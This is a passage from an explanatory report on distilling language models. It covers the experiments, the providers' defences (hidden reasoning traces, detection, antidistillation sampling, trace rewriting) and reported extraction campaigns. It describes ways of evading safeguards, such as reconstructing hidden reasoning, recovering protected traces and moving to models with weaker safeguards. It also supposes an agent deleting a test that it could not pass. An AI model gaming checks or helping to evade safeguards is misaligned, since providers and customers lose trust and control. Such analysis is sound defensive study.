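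The main comparison used a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, both from the Qwen3 family. These are average scores on four competition tests:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6% |
| Copying the teacher's text | 17.3% |
| Using the teacher's probabilities on the student's own attempts | 32.8% |
| Using the teacher's rubrics on the student's own attempts | 45.9% |
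| *The teacher itself* | *56.5%* |

The rubrics worked better than even the teacher's full probabilities. Hong and colleagues found a likely reason when they ranked a fixed set of attempts by each signal. The rubric ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 90% of the time, while the probability the teacher assigned to an attempt's text did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. A teacher apparently assigns a higher probability to fluent but mistaken reasoning in a familiar style than to correct reasoning in an unfamiliar one.

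The researchers also tried simpler verdicts with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 24.2% to 62.5% with a single overall grade for each attempt, and to 65.0% with the full rubric. Rubrics written from the question alone gave 60.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from having a competent judge, and the teacher's solutions added only a few points.

The copying result calls for some caution. A gain of 1.7 points is far below the 25 to 53 points that Ficek and colleagues obtained from a teacher's traces, so this setting was probably a poor one for copying. The main comparisons also omit a student rewarded only for matching the known answer, which might have done as well in mathematics without a teacher. Outside mathematics, the rubrics added only 0.8 points on graduate-level science questions and 1.6 on a medical test.

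Like other reinforcement learning, training on a teacher's grades does little for a student that never gets close to a solution, while copying the teacher's solutions can still help it. A developer can also pay for those solutions once and train any number of students on them. Grades apply only to one student's attempts at one stage of its training, so the teacher has to keep grading throughout training unless the developer trains a reward model.

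## Why customers must be shown what a student needs

Customers buy code, explanations and the work of agents, and all of these make good training data. The case that a provider can't sell them without also supplying distillers has four steps:

1. Customers pay for text they can use, and they can use most of it only if it arrives complete.
2. Stored with its request, that text is a training example.
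3. A single request seldom shows whether the sender will use the answer, train a model on it, or do both.
4. So a provider that serves ordinary customers will also serve some distillers.

Each step is true of most of what providers sell today, with some exceptions. Most of a provider's defences are attempts to widen those exceptions.

### What the customer has to receive

Customers need complete code, because a script with a line missing won't run and nobody can maintain a program they can't read. Tool calls have to reach the customer's software, because it runs the tools and sends the results back to the model. By the end of a job, the customer therefore has the full record of the agent's actions and their results, but not the reasoning between the actions.

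Explanations let a reader check the answer. Someone who receives only "3 by 6 or 4 by 4" for the rectangle problem can confirm that both rectangles work, but has to solve the problem themselves to find out whether there are others. The factorisation shows in one line that there are no others. Without explanations, customers would have to trust the answers or redo the work they had paid for.

Some customers need much less. If someone wants a single matrix transposed, the provider can run the script itself and return the matrix. A mail service that sorts messages into spam and not spam needs only a label, which carries at most one bit. A provider can also run an agent on its own machines and return only the finished repair, which in the spreadsheet example was one corrected line. This keeps the searches and tests private, but the customer has to upload its code and accept a change without seeing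 how the agent tested it. Some customers will like the convenience, but a company that builds its own software on a model needs the model's output at every step.

### What providers have withdrawn

Providers can more easily withhold output that most customers never look at. OpenAI and Google restricted detailed log-probabilities in 2024, after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had used them to recover the last layer of parameters in some of OpenAI's smaller models. At each step, a language model produces a list of d internal numbers, where d is often a few thousand. The last layer multiplies these by a fixed table of parameters to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Log-probabilities are those scores minus a constant. Across any number of requests, the lists of 100,000 scores can vary in only d independent ways. A customer who can reconstruct enough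 of these lists in full can therefore work out d and, up to a change of coordinates, the table of parameters.

Carlini and colleagues were copying one layer of parameters, not distilling the model, but the restriction slows distillation too. It also makes the model less useful to ordinary customers. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims and sends a claim to a person whenever the model gives its label a probability below 90%. With log-probabilities, the insurer can get that probability from one request. Without them, it has to repeat the request and count how often the model gives the same label. Measuring a probability near 90% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 requests.

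The larger change is the withdrawal of reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company no longer returns the raw text because of the risk of unauthorised distillation, and that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training. The Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise describes attempts to obtain Gemini's full traces as attacks on something Google has to protect. According to a news agency report carried by The Tribune, OpenAI says a trace can contain material withheld from the final answer, and can help others reproduce the model's abilities without the safeguards that apply to its visible output.

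For customers, the loss is greatest when something goes wrong. An agent repairing a program might delete one of its tests. The visible record would show the deletion, and the reasoning summary might describe it as tidying up the test files. The trace might show that the agent mistook the test for a duplicate, or that it removed the test because it couldn't get it to pass. These two reasons call for different corrections, and an auditor would judge them very differently. The customer can ask the model why it deleted the test, but the reply is new text written after the event. A trace may also misrepresent the model's reasons, so it's hard to say how much reliable information customers have lost.

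When a model's reasoning is hidden, customers also pay for text they can't inspect. Suppose a model reasons for 8,793 tokens, R1's average on competition problems, and then writes a 500-token answer. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, the customer pays nearly 19 cents, and only one cent of that is for the text they can read.

Some protections restrict what customers can do with a conversation. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. This is meant to make the reasoning harder to extract. The restriction presumably also affects developers who shorten old tool results to save tokens.

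### The price of a training set

A single answer, however, teaches a student model very little. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power is available for training. A provider therefore doesn't have to protect every answer if it can make large numbers of them hard to get.

Price does little to prevent this. Take a training set about the size of the one DeepSeek used for its students, with 800,000 answers of 6,000 visible tokens each. That is 4.8 billion tokens, which cost $96,000 at $20 per million. The same price gives these figures for some actual and estimated amounts:

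| Material | Output tokens | Cost at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 800,000 answers of 6,000 tokens | 4.8 billion | $96,000 |
| DeepSeek's examples for its students, from its own averages | 4.3 billion | $86,000 |
| R1's fine-tuning data, as estimated by Epoch AI | 6.4 billion | $128,000 |
| The campaign Google reported in February | 1 to 2.5 billion | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| The three campaigns Anthropic reported in February | 150 to 400 billion | $3 million to $8 million |

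The last three token counts come from *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report's figures for the two companies' campaigns are rough estimates based on Lambert's method.

The $96,000 covers only the answers, not the requests, which usually cost less per token, or any hidden reasoning. If the model also generated 9,000 hidden tokens for each answer, the bill would be $240,000. If only 40% of the answers then passed a check for correctness, a developer who wanted 800,000 correct ones would pay $600,000. The developer also needs a base model and the computing power to fine-tune it. CNAS estimates that the training runs needed to measure what distillation adds to a frontier model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the text is a small part of what a serious competitor spends.

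Raising the price would hurt ordinary customers more than the distiller. If a software company's 1,000 programmers each receive 240,000 tokens a day from coding agents, the company buys 4.8 billion tokens in 20 working days. It pays $96,000 every month, while the distiller pays once and keeps the training set. At ten times the price, the distiller's bill would be under a million dollars, while the software company's would be nearly a million every month. A limit on volume has a similar problem, because it would have to stop the distiller without stopping the programmers.

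### One request and many

Anthropic has published an approximation of a prompt in which distillers repeatedly asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many customers want exactly this kind of answer. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the purpose becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

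Many requests can identify a distiller far more reliably than one. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a distiller, and distillers send a certain kind of request twice as often as other customers. A single such request raises the chance that its sender is a distiller from 0.1% to 0.2%. If each such request were independent evidence of the same strength, ten requests would raise the chance to 51%, and 20 would raise it to 99.9%.

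In practice, one customer's requests are strongly correlated. A law firm that uses a model to summarise 50,000 contracts sends the same instructions 50,000 times, and after the first few requests the rest reveal almost nothing new about the firm's purpose. According to Anthropic, the signs of distillation are a huge volume of requests in a few areas, high repetition, and content that closely matches what is valuable for training. A research group that was only testing Claude on 10,000 programming problems would show all of these signs.

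Providers therefore also look at who is sending the requests. CNAS groups the evidence into the content of requests, the identity behind an account, the network it connects from, and the account's behaviour over time. A thousand accounts that share payment details and switch to a new model on the same day are suspicious even if every request looks ordinary. The third step of the argument is much weaker for large campaigns than for single requests, mainly because providers can use evidence from outside the text.

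Even a good detector will flag some innocent customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 24,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 21,600 distillers and nearly 10,000 ordinary customers. Anthropic can require the holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and bans those who don't. An innocent customer who verifies their identity loses some time and privacy but keeps their access.

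A developer also has to see the requests. Many customers use Claude or GPT models through a cloud company, and CNAS points out that the developer may then see little or nothing of what they send. AWS promises its customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the models' developers. Businesses with confidential data want that promise, but the promise also keeps a developer from connecting suspicious requests on AWS with those it receives directly.

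Pattern detection fails completely when the requests come from real customers with no plan to distil anything. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediary services. Those people wanted the answers themselves, and the transcripts became training data only after someone else sold them.

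### Refusing and vetting

A provider has more control over subjects in which few customers need full access. For example, it can refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and most programmers will never notice. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, tried to collect Fable's cybersecurity skills before it released GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. It says Zhipu's staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker.

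Biology is harder, because the same question can serve drug development or the design of a poison. Anthropic concludes that screening software can't reliably tell the difference in highly technical work, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. It has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, two models it doesn't offer to the general public. This fits the view that restricting access works, though Anthropic can't be sure it has seen every attempt.

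Vetting works because these markets are small. A laboratory that needs help with toxic compounds can wait while the provider checks its credentials, but somebody who wants a script fixed this afternoon will use a competitor. Even moderate checks burden some customers more than others. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had exploited these routes most often. Many of the legitimate customers who use them are students, independent researchers and small companies with few other ways to get access.

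Restricting one subject may not keep a student from becoming capable in it. Anthropic says its research found that distilled models can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected text contains little about those subjects. It gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. OpenAI's study of skills transferring from harmless work to cyberattacks addressed the same concern. If the effect is large, a provider would also have to vet customers who use its model for ordinary reasoning and programming, which make up most of its business.

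### The campaigns that companies and agencies report

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all described distillation campaigns in 2026. So did three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which issued a joint advisory (AA26-251A) in September. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarises the advisory. Everything in the table is the accuser's account, and outsiders can't inspect the request logs behind it.

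| Accuser | Alleged distiller | Scale | What the distiller sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | Not named | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning in languages other than English |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grades for reinforcement learning, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
| | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
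| | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long agent tasks |
| | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers' requests |
| | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning traces, coding sessions |
| | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning traces, data cleaning, grading, cybersecurity |
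| | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding sessions, judgements of answers |
| OpenAI, September 30 | A core group associated with Moonshot | 16,000 requests in two days, and a wider group of over 15,000 users | Reasoning traces |
| US agencies, September | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision, writing |

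Anthropic's September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times its February total, but the two totals can't be compared directly. Alibaba accounts for four fifths of the September total, and Anthropic may also have become better at detecting campaigns. An exchange is also not always a new training example. Most of the more than three million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up text that Zhipu had already collected.

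OpenAI counted far fewer requests, with 16,000 suspicious ones on July 24 and 25 from more than 4,000 users. That is about four each, so looking at a single account may reveal little. OpenAI says the operators got the models to reproduce protected reasoning without breaking its encryption or directly accessing stored conversations.

All the accusers say the accused were interested in reasoning, and most also mention coding or agents. In the experiments, training on these kinds of output produced some of the largest gains in students, so the reported choices make technical sense. Reasoning, coding and agentic work are also among the abilities customers care about most, so a provider can't easily reserve them for a few vetted users.

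Anthropic's account of Moonshot comes close to demonstrating the argument from customer need directly. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and displayed the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges and used them to obtain reasoning traces for training. If this is right, the same Claude answer satisfied a customer and became training data, and the request looked ordinary because an ordinary user had written it. Some of those users had included confidential material, which they had no reason to think Anthropic would receive.

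### What the accused and the sceptics reply

Moonshot had not publicly responded to a White House accusation about its Kimi K3 model by July 23, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had also not replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The silence is weak evidence either way, since a company facing possible sanctions has legal reasons to say little.

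A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that the country's AI development came from self-reliance and objected to politicising technology, according to *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (Gokce, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the American agencies' accusations had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

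The factual and legal objections are separate. The agencies accept that distillation is common and legitimate in AI development, but object to its scale and malicious use in these cases. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies are also being sued by writers, artists and publishers for training on their work. If those companies were entitled to learn from other people's text, it may be hard to explain why nobody may learn from theirs. The companies can answer that their customers agreed to terms that forbid it, and that using stolen payment cards and false identities is fraud whatever the rules on training, but neither answer settles whether the provider owns the text.

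Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Fable to help develop Kimi K3. Some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because so little time had passed between the two releases. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers cited a lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

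### What similar outputs can prove

People had suspected distillation almost as soon as K3 came out, because it sometimes called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot that spread widely and an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

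A model that calls itself Claude has very probably learned from text that Claude wrote, but that text may have reached it in several ways. Its developer may have bought the answers from Anthropic in breach of Anthropic's terms. The answers may have come from a public data set, or from web pages, like the OpenAI text in DeepSeek's pre-training data. Or the developer may have distilled another company's model that had learned from Claude. In Moonshot's case, if Anthropic's claim about forwarded requests is true, a screenshot from Kimi's service might show an answer written by Claude. Researchers can rule this out by running the model's published weights on their own machines.

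Similarity in style is even weaker evidence, because a student can copy a teacher's style without its ability, as the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT did. A developer can also rewrite the teacher's text or filter out its name before training, so a capable student may have learned a great deal from Claude without sounding like it or calling itself Claude.

Unlike outputs, request logs show that particular accounts asked for particular text, and payment or network data can connect those accounts to a company. These records don't show what the company did with the text afterwards. Attribution can also be uncertain. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. But according to the fuller account in The Tribune, OpenAI attributed a core group of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot and said it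 was unclear whether a single actor was behind all of it.

Even logs and outputs together wouldn't show how much distillation contributed to a model. CNAS, which regards these campaigns as a serious threat, says that measuring this directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders can't do this because they have neither the base model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on practical tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern, but so could a decision to spend limited resources on economically useful skills, and training on the benchmark's own problems could also contribute.

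CNAS argues that capable companies in a very competitive market wouldn't keep running such campaigns unless the campaigns helped them. This inference is stronger the more the campaigns cost. A company might spend $96,000 on text just to find out whether it helps. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as those in Lambert's February estimate, they would total 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. At $20 per million tokens, that would cost $28 million to $75 million, more than most companies would spend on an experiment. But Anthropic says that distillers' accounts often depend on stolen cards and API keys, so the operators could have paid far less.

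## What still transfers when reasoning is hidden or altered

A provider that withholds a reasoning trace still returns the answer and often a summary of the reasoning. Another model may be able to fill in the missing steps. Suppose the summary for the rectangle problem mentions trying small cases, factorising, and ruling out negative factors. Anyone who knows school algebra could write a plausible trace from that summary and the answer, even if they would not have thought of the factorisation themselves.

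An outline can help a lot because it makes every step easier. In an invented example, a weak model that gets each of five steps right 60% of the time solves 8% of problems. If an outline raises its success rate to 95% per step, it solves 77%. The reasoning the weak model writes doesn't have to match the hidden trace, because a student can learn from reasoning that the teacher never used.

### Students trained on reconstructed reasoning

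Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, reconstructed reasoning for GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model that hides its traces. They used traces from an open reasoning model to train a second model, which wrote reasoning to fit GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries. They then fine-tuned student models on the reconstructed reasoning for 10,000 questions. They estimated that GPT-5 mini's summaries were about a fifth as long as its hidden reasoning. The answers and summaries cost about $70.

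Their headline result is that one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, went from 56.8% to 77.6% on MATH500. The model scored 71.2% before any of this training and fell to 56.8% after training on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries alone. About 14 of the 21 points therefore only recover that loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's developers had already tuned the model carefully for such problems, and that training on short answers disrupted its reasoning.

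GPT-5 mini may have contributed nothing to the other six points. The open model was DeepSeek's R1, which scores 91.6% on MATH500, almost the same as GPT-5 mini's 92.0%. Training the student directly on R1's traces gave 79.8%, so a developer with access to R1 would have done better without GPT-5 mini.

The table gives the Qwen student's results on MATH500, JEEBench (questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam) and LiveCodeBench. The weaker open model is the smallest of DeepSeek's own students, with 1.5 billion parameters.

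| What the student learned from | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers | 58.0% | 21.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| R1's traces, without GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Reasoning reconstructed with R1's help | 77.6% | 42.3% | 28.9% |
| The weaker open model's traces, without GPT-5 mini | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
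| Reasoning reconstructed with the weaker model's help | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |

With the weaker open model, GPT-5 mini's outputs raised the student's MATH500 score from 63.2% to 73.2% and its JEEBench score by 12 points. But these scores were only two and three points higher than before training, and the student got worse at programming. With a Llama student of 8 billion parameters, the weaker model's own traces worked slightly better on MATH500 than the reconstructions (48.8% versus 48.3%).

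In a cleaner test, Zhang and colleagues treated R1 as the target, withheld its traces, and used the 1.5-billion-parameter model to help reconstruct them. Because R1's real traces are public, they could also measure what a student would have gained from training on the real ones.

| Student and test | No further training | Reconstructed traces | R1's real traces | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
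| Qwen, MATH500 | 71.2% | 71.8% | 79.8% | 7% |
| Qwen, JEEBench | 28.3% | 36.3% | 44.8% | 48% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 42.1% | 50.2% | 64.4% | 36% |
| Llama, JEEBench | 16.6% | 24.2% | 28.1% | 66% |

So hiding the traces removed between a third and nearly all of the benefit. Much of the benefit that remained came from the summaries. When the reconstruction used only R1's answers, the Qwen student scored 66.4% on MATH500, below its starting score, and 29.7% on JEEBench.

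The Qwen student scored 67.0% on MATH500 after training on reconstructions for 5,000 questions, and 80.8% with reconstructions for 15,000. Both runs used R1's help, though, and larger training sets usually improve results whatever their source. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to be most useful when the target is much stronger than any model the distiller already has. That case matters most to a leading provider, but the study's main commercial target was no stronger than R1.

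### Why reinforcement learning makes rough reasoning more useful

Javaheri and colleagues argue that experiments like these stop too early, because a serious developer would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. The table shows the combination's average gain over either method alone on three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder Minerva and MATH500.

| Student | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
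|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |

The teacher's text added six or seven points over reinforcement learning alone for the Llama and Gemma students, but at most 1.3 points for the Qwen students.

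A measure called pass@k helps to explain why the two methods work well together. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k shows which problems a model can solve at all. If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, but its pass@128 is more than 90%.

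Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Javaheri and colleagues found.

| Student | Success per attempt, easy problem | Success per attempt, hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 56% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 56% |
| After distillation | 60% | 5% | 33% | Nearly 100% |
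| After distillation, then reinforcement learning | 95% | 80% | 88% | Nearly 100% |

Reinforcement learning alone greatly improves accuracy on the easy problem but can do little on the hard one, because the student has almost no correct solutions to learn from. If training uses groups of 16 attempts, only 1.6% of groups contain a correct solution to the hard problem. After distillation, 56% do, and reinforcement learning can then make those solutions more common.

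A rough reconstruction may therefore be good enough, because it only has to get the student to produce correct attempts often enough for reinforcement learning to build on them.

### Reconstructed traces after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues tested this with an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they had its full traces for comparison. A 3-billion-parameter model rebuilt the reasoning from summaries. The student was the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

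| Training | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Reconstructed traces | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Reconstructed traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, after a second round of both | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
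| Reconstructed traces, after a second round of both | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

After distillation alone, the student trained on reconstructions looked clearly worse than the one trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two scored about the same on the harder tests, averaging 21.8% with reconstructions and 21.5% with full traces. Javaheri and colleagues base their main comparison on these tests because a distiller presumably wants a teacher's help with problems its own model can't solve.

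Reconstruction worked less well on GSM8K. The student trained on reconstructed traces finished 12 points behind the one trained on full traces, and four points behind a student that had no distillation. A second round of both kinds of training removed that gap but opened one of about two points on the harder tests. The student trained on reconstructed traces therefore "nearly matched" the other only on some tests and at some stages.

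This study also included a control that Zhang and colleagues' best result does not pass. When the 3-billion-parameter model wrote reasoning without seeing any summaries, training on that reasoning gave no benefit on hard problems after reinforcement learning, so the useful information must have come from the teacher.

Javaheri and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, students trained on reconstructions did about as well after reinforcement learning as students trained on full traces. The team had no full Gemini traces for comparison. The full traces for the other two models came from recovering the hidden reasoning directly. Providers report fixes for this kind of recovery, and OpenAI says the rate of successful recovery fell from 54.0% to 0.2%.

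All these experiments were on mathematics, and the students trained with reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters. The results also depended heavily on the choice of student. Qwen 2.5 students ended with the same scores whether they had learned from full traces, from reconstructions or without a teacher. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that this family improves under reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to the quality of the training signal. The main evidence therefore comes from a single small Llama model.

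The questions were also easy for the commercial teachers. Claude's traces had a median length of 175 tokens, whereas R1 uses thousands on a competition problem. A summary of such a short trace can keep almost everything in it. The tests also cut off the students' responses at 2,048 tokens. OpenAI's study found that after reinforcement learning, exact traces had an advantage only at the largest computing budget. Reconstructions may well do worse on problems that take a long time to solve.

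### Changing the teacher's choice of tokens

Providers could also use antidistillation, which means showing the reasoning in a form that teaches a student model less. Most research on it alters reasoning traces, which the large commercial providers already withhold. If it works, the main benefit is that customers could see more of the reasoning than a summary contains. It would do less to protect the finished code and explanations that a provider has to return intact.

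Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed one of the best-known methods in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Their method shifts the teacher's token probabilities towards tokens that should harm a student trained on them:

p_new(a) = p_teacher(a) · e^(λΔ(a)) / Z

Δ(a) = [log p_worse(a) − log p_proxy(a)] / ε

Here a is a possible next token, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will use, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It makes a second version of the proxy by moving the parameters a small step, scaled by ε, in the direction that makes the model worse at some task. Δ(a) is positive if the worse version gives a higher probability to token a than the original proxy does. The number λ sets the strength of the effect.

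The second formula estimates how much harm a token would do. Training on token a moves a student's parameters in the direction that makes that token more likely. For a small step, the effect on the task loss is proportional to the dot product of two gradients, one for the task loss and one for log p_proxy(a). Moving the proxy's parameters a small step along the task-loss gradient changes log p_proxy(a) in proportion to the same dot product. The provider can therefore score the whole vocabulary at once by comparing the proxy before and after that step, without training a student on each token.

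The method does little harm where several tokens would work equally well. Suppose the teacher gives "rows" 60% and "lines" 40%, and λΔ is 0 for "rows" and 3 for "lines". The chance of "lines" rises to 93%, and the reader loses nothing. But the formula doesn't account for whether a token is true, so the method can also make false answers more likely. If the teacher completes "The capital of France is" with 98% for "Paris" and 1% for "Lyon", and λΔ is 3 for "Lyon" and 0 for everything else, the chance of "Lyon" rises to about 17%.

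The damage is often visible. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, show traces with broken grammar, nonsensical words and loops of repeated tokens, and point out that a distiller can recognise and discard them. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a language model rate 150 traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability. The original traces averaged 4.01, while those from antidistillation sampling averaged 2.71.

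### The retest after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at several strengths, which they describe by the percentage of its normal accuracy that the teacher lost. Even the weakest setting that they followed with reinforcement learning reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, more than they think a provider would accept. The table gives the students' average scores on the same three mathematics tests.

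| Teacher's relative loss of accuracy | Qwen, 0.5 billion: distillation | Qwen: then reinforcement learning | Llama, 3 billion: distillation | Llama: then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| *No distillation* | | *40.3%* | | *24.3%* |

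For the Qwen student, the defence worked only until reinforcement learning. A 30% loss of accuracy in the teacher lowered the student's score by about seven points after distillation, but made no difference after reinforcement learning. The last row shows that even undamaged traces helped this student little. They left it only 0.3 points ahead of one that had not been trained on the teacher's outputs, so reinforcement learning could close the gap almost by itself.

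The defence worked for the Llama student, which had more to gain from the teacher. The gap between students trained on unaltered traces and those trained at the 10% setting grew from 1.4 points after distillation to 5.6 after reinforcement learning. Students trained on the altered traces did worse than one trained without a teacher. Javaheri and colleagues accept that the method can sometimes work, but suggest that these students may just have had a worse teacher.

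Settings that lowered the performance of the Llama student's teacher by less than 10% didn't noticeably harm the student, even before reinforcement learning. This is probably the most serious objection to the method, because a provider would have to make its model worse for customers before it harmed a distiller.

### Rewriting the finished trace

A provider can avoid that trade-off by letting the teacher solve the problem normally and changing the trace afterwards. Ma and colleagues had a second model rewrite each trace, keeping the final answer. An automatic search over instructions found that the most harmful rewrites used obscure, formal and densely technical language. These are the students' scores on GSM8K:

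| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

These losses are far larger than those from antidistillation sampling. The teacher's accuracy also rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriting model had 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion and corrected some of its mistakes. That improvement wouldn't carry over to a company selling the strongest model available, since it would have no stronger model to do the rewriting.

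When a 120-billion-parameter model served as both teacher and rewriter, the teacher's accuracy stayed about the same (93.5% before rewriting and 93.3% after), while the 3-billion-parameter Llama student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. But the provider would have to run a second large model over every trace. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a rewriter of the same size, the same student scored 30.2% after training on the rewritten traces, compared with 57.7% after training on the originals.

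It is hard to judge how much worse the rewritten traces are for readers. A language model scored them 3.83 out of 5, close to the 4.01 it gave the originals. But the winning instruction was explicitly meant to make the text unclear to non-specialists, and a model may easily follow prose that a customer would give up on.

It is also unclear why rewriting works so well. When Ma and colleagues asked the teacher to use similar language from the start, students trained on its traces learned almost as well as those trained on ordinary ones. Either the vocabulary matters less than some other change made in rewriting, such as missing steps, or the teacher largely ignored the instruction.

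The low scores may also mean that the rewritten text damaged skills the students already had. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, which used a different set-up, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 49.9% on GSM8K before any training, well above the 13.6% it scored here after distillation. A developer who saw such a drop could return to the original model, and reinforcement learning might restore the skills quickly.

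Rewriting can also mark a trace while keeping it useful. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues planted an arbitrary association in 10% of the traces. A student model trained on them learns the association and reproduces it when prompted about it. With 20 test questions, they identified at least 99% of the students trained on marked traces and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the others. This wouldn't prevent distillation, but it could give a provider better evidence of it than a similar style would.

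### Keeping the information and changing the order

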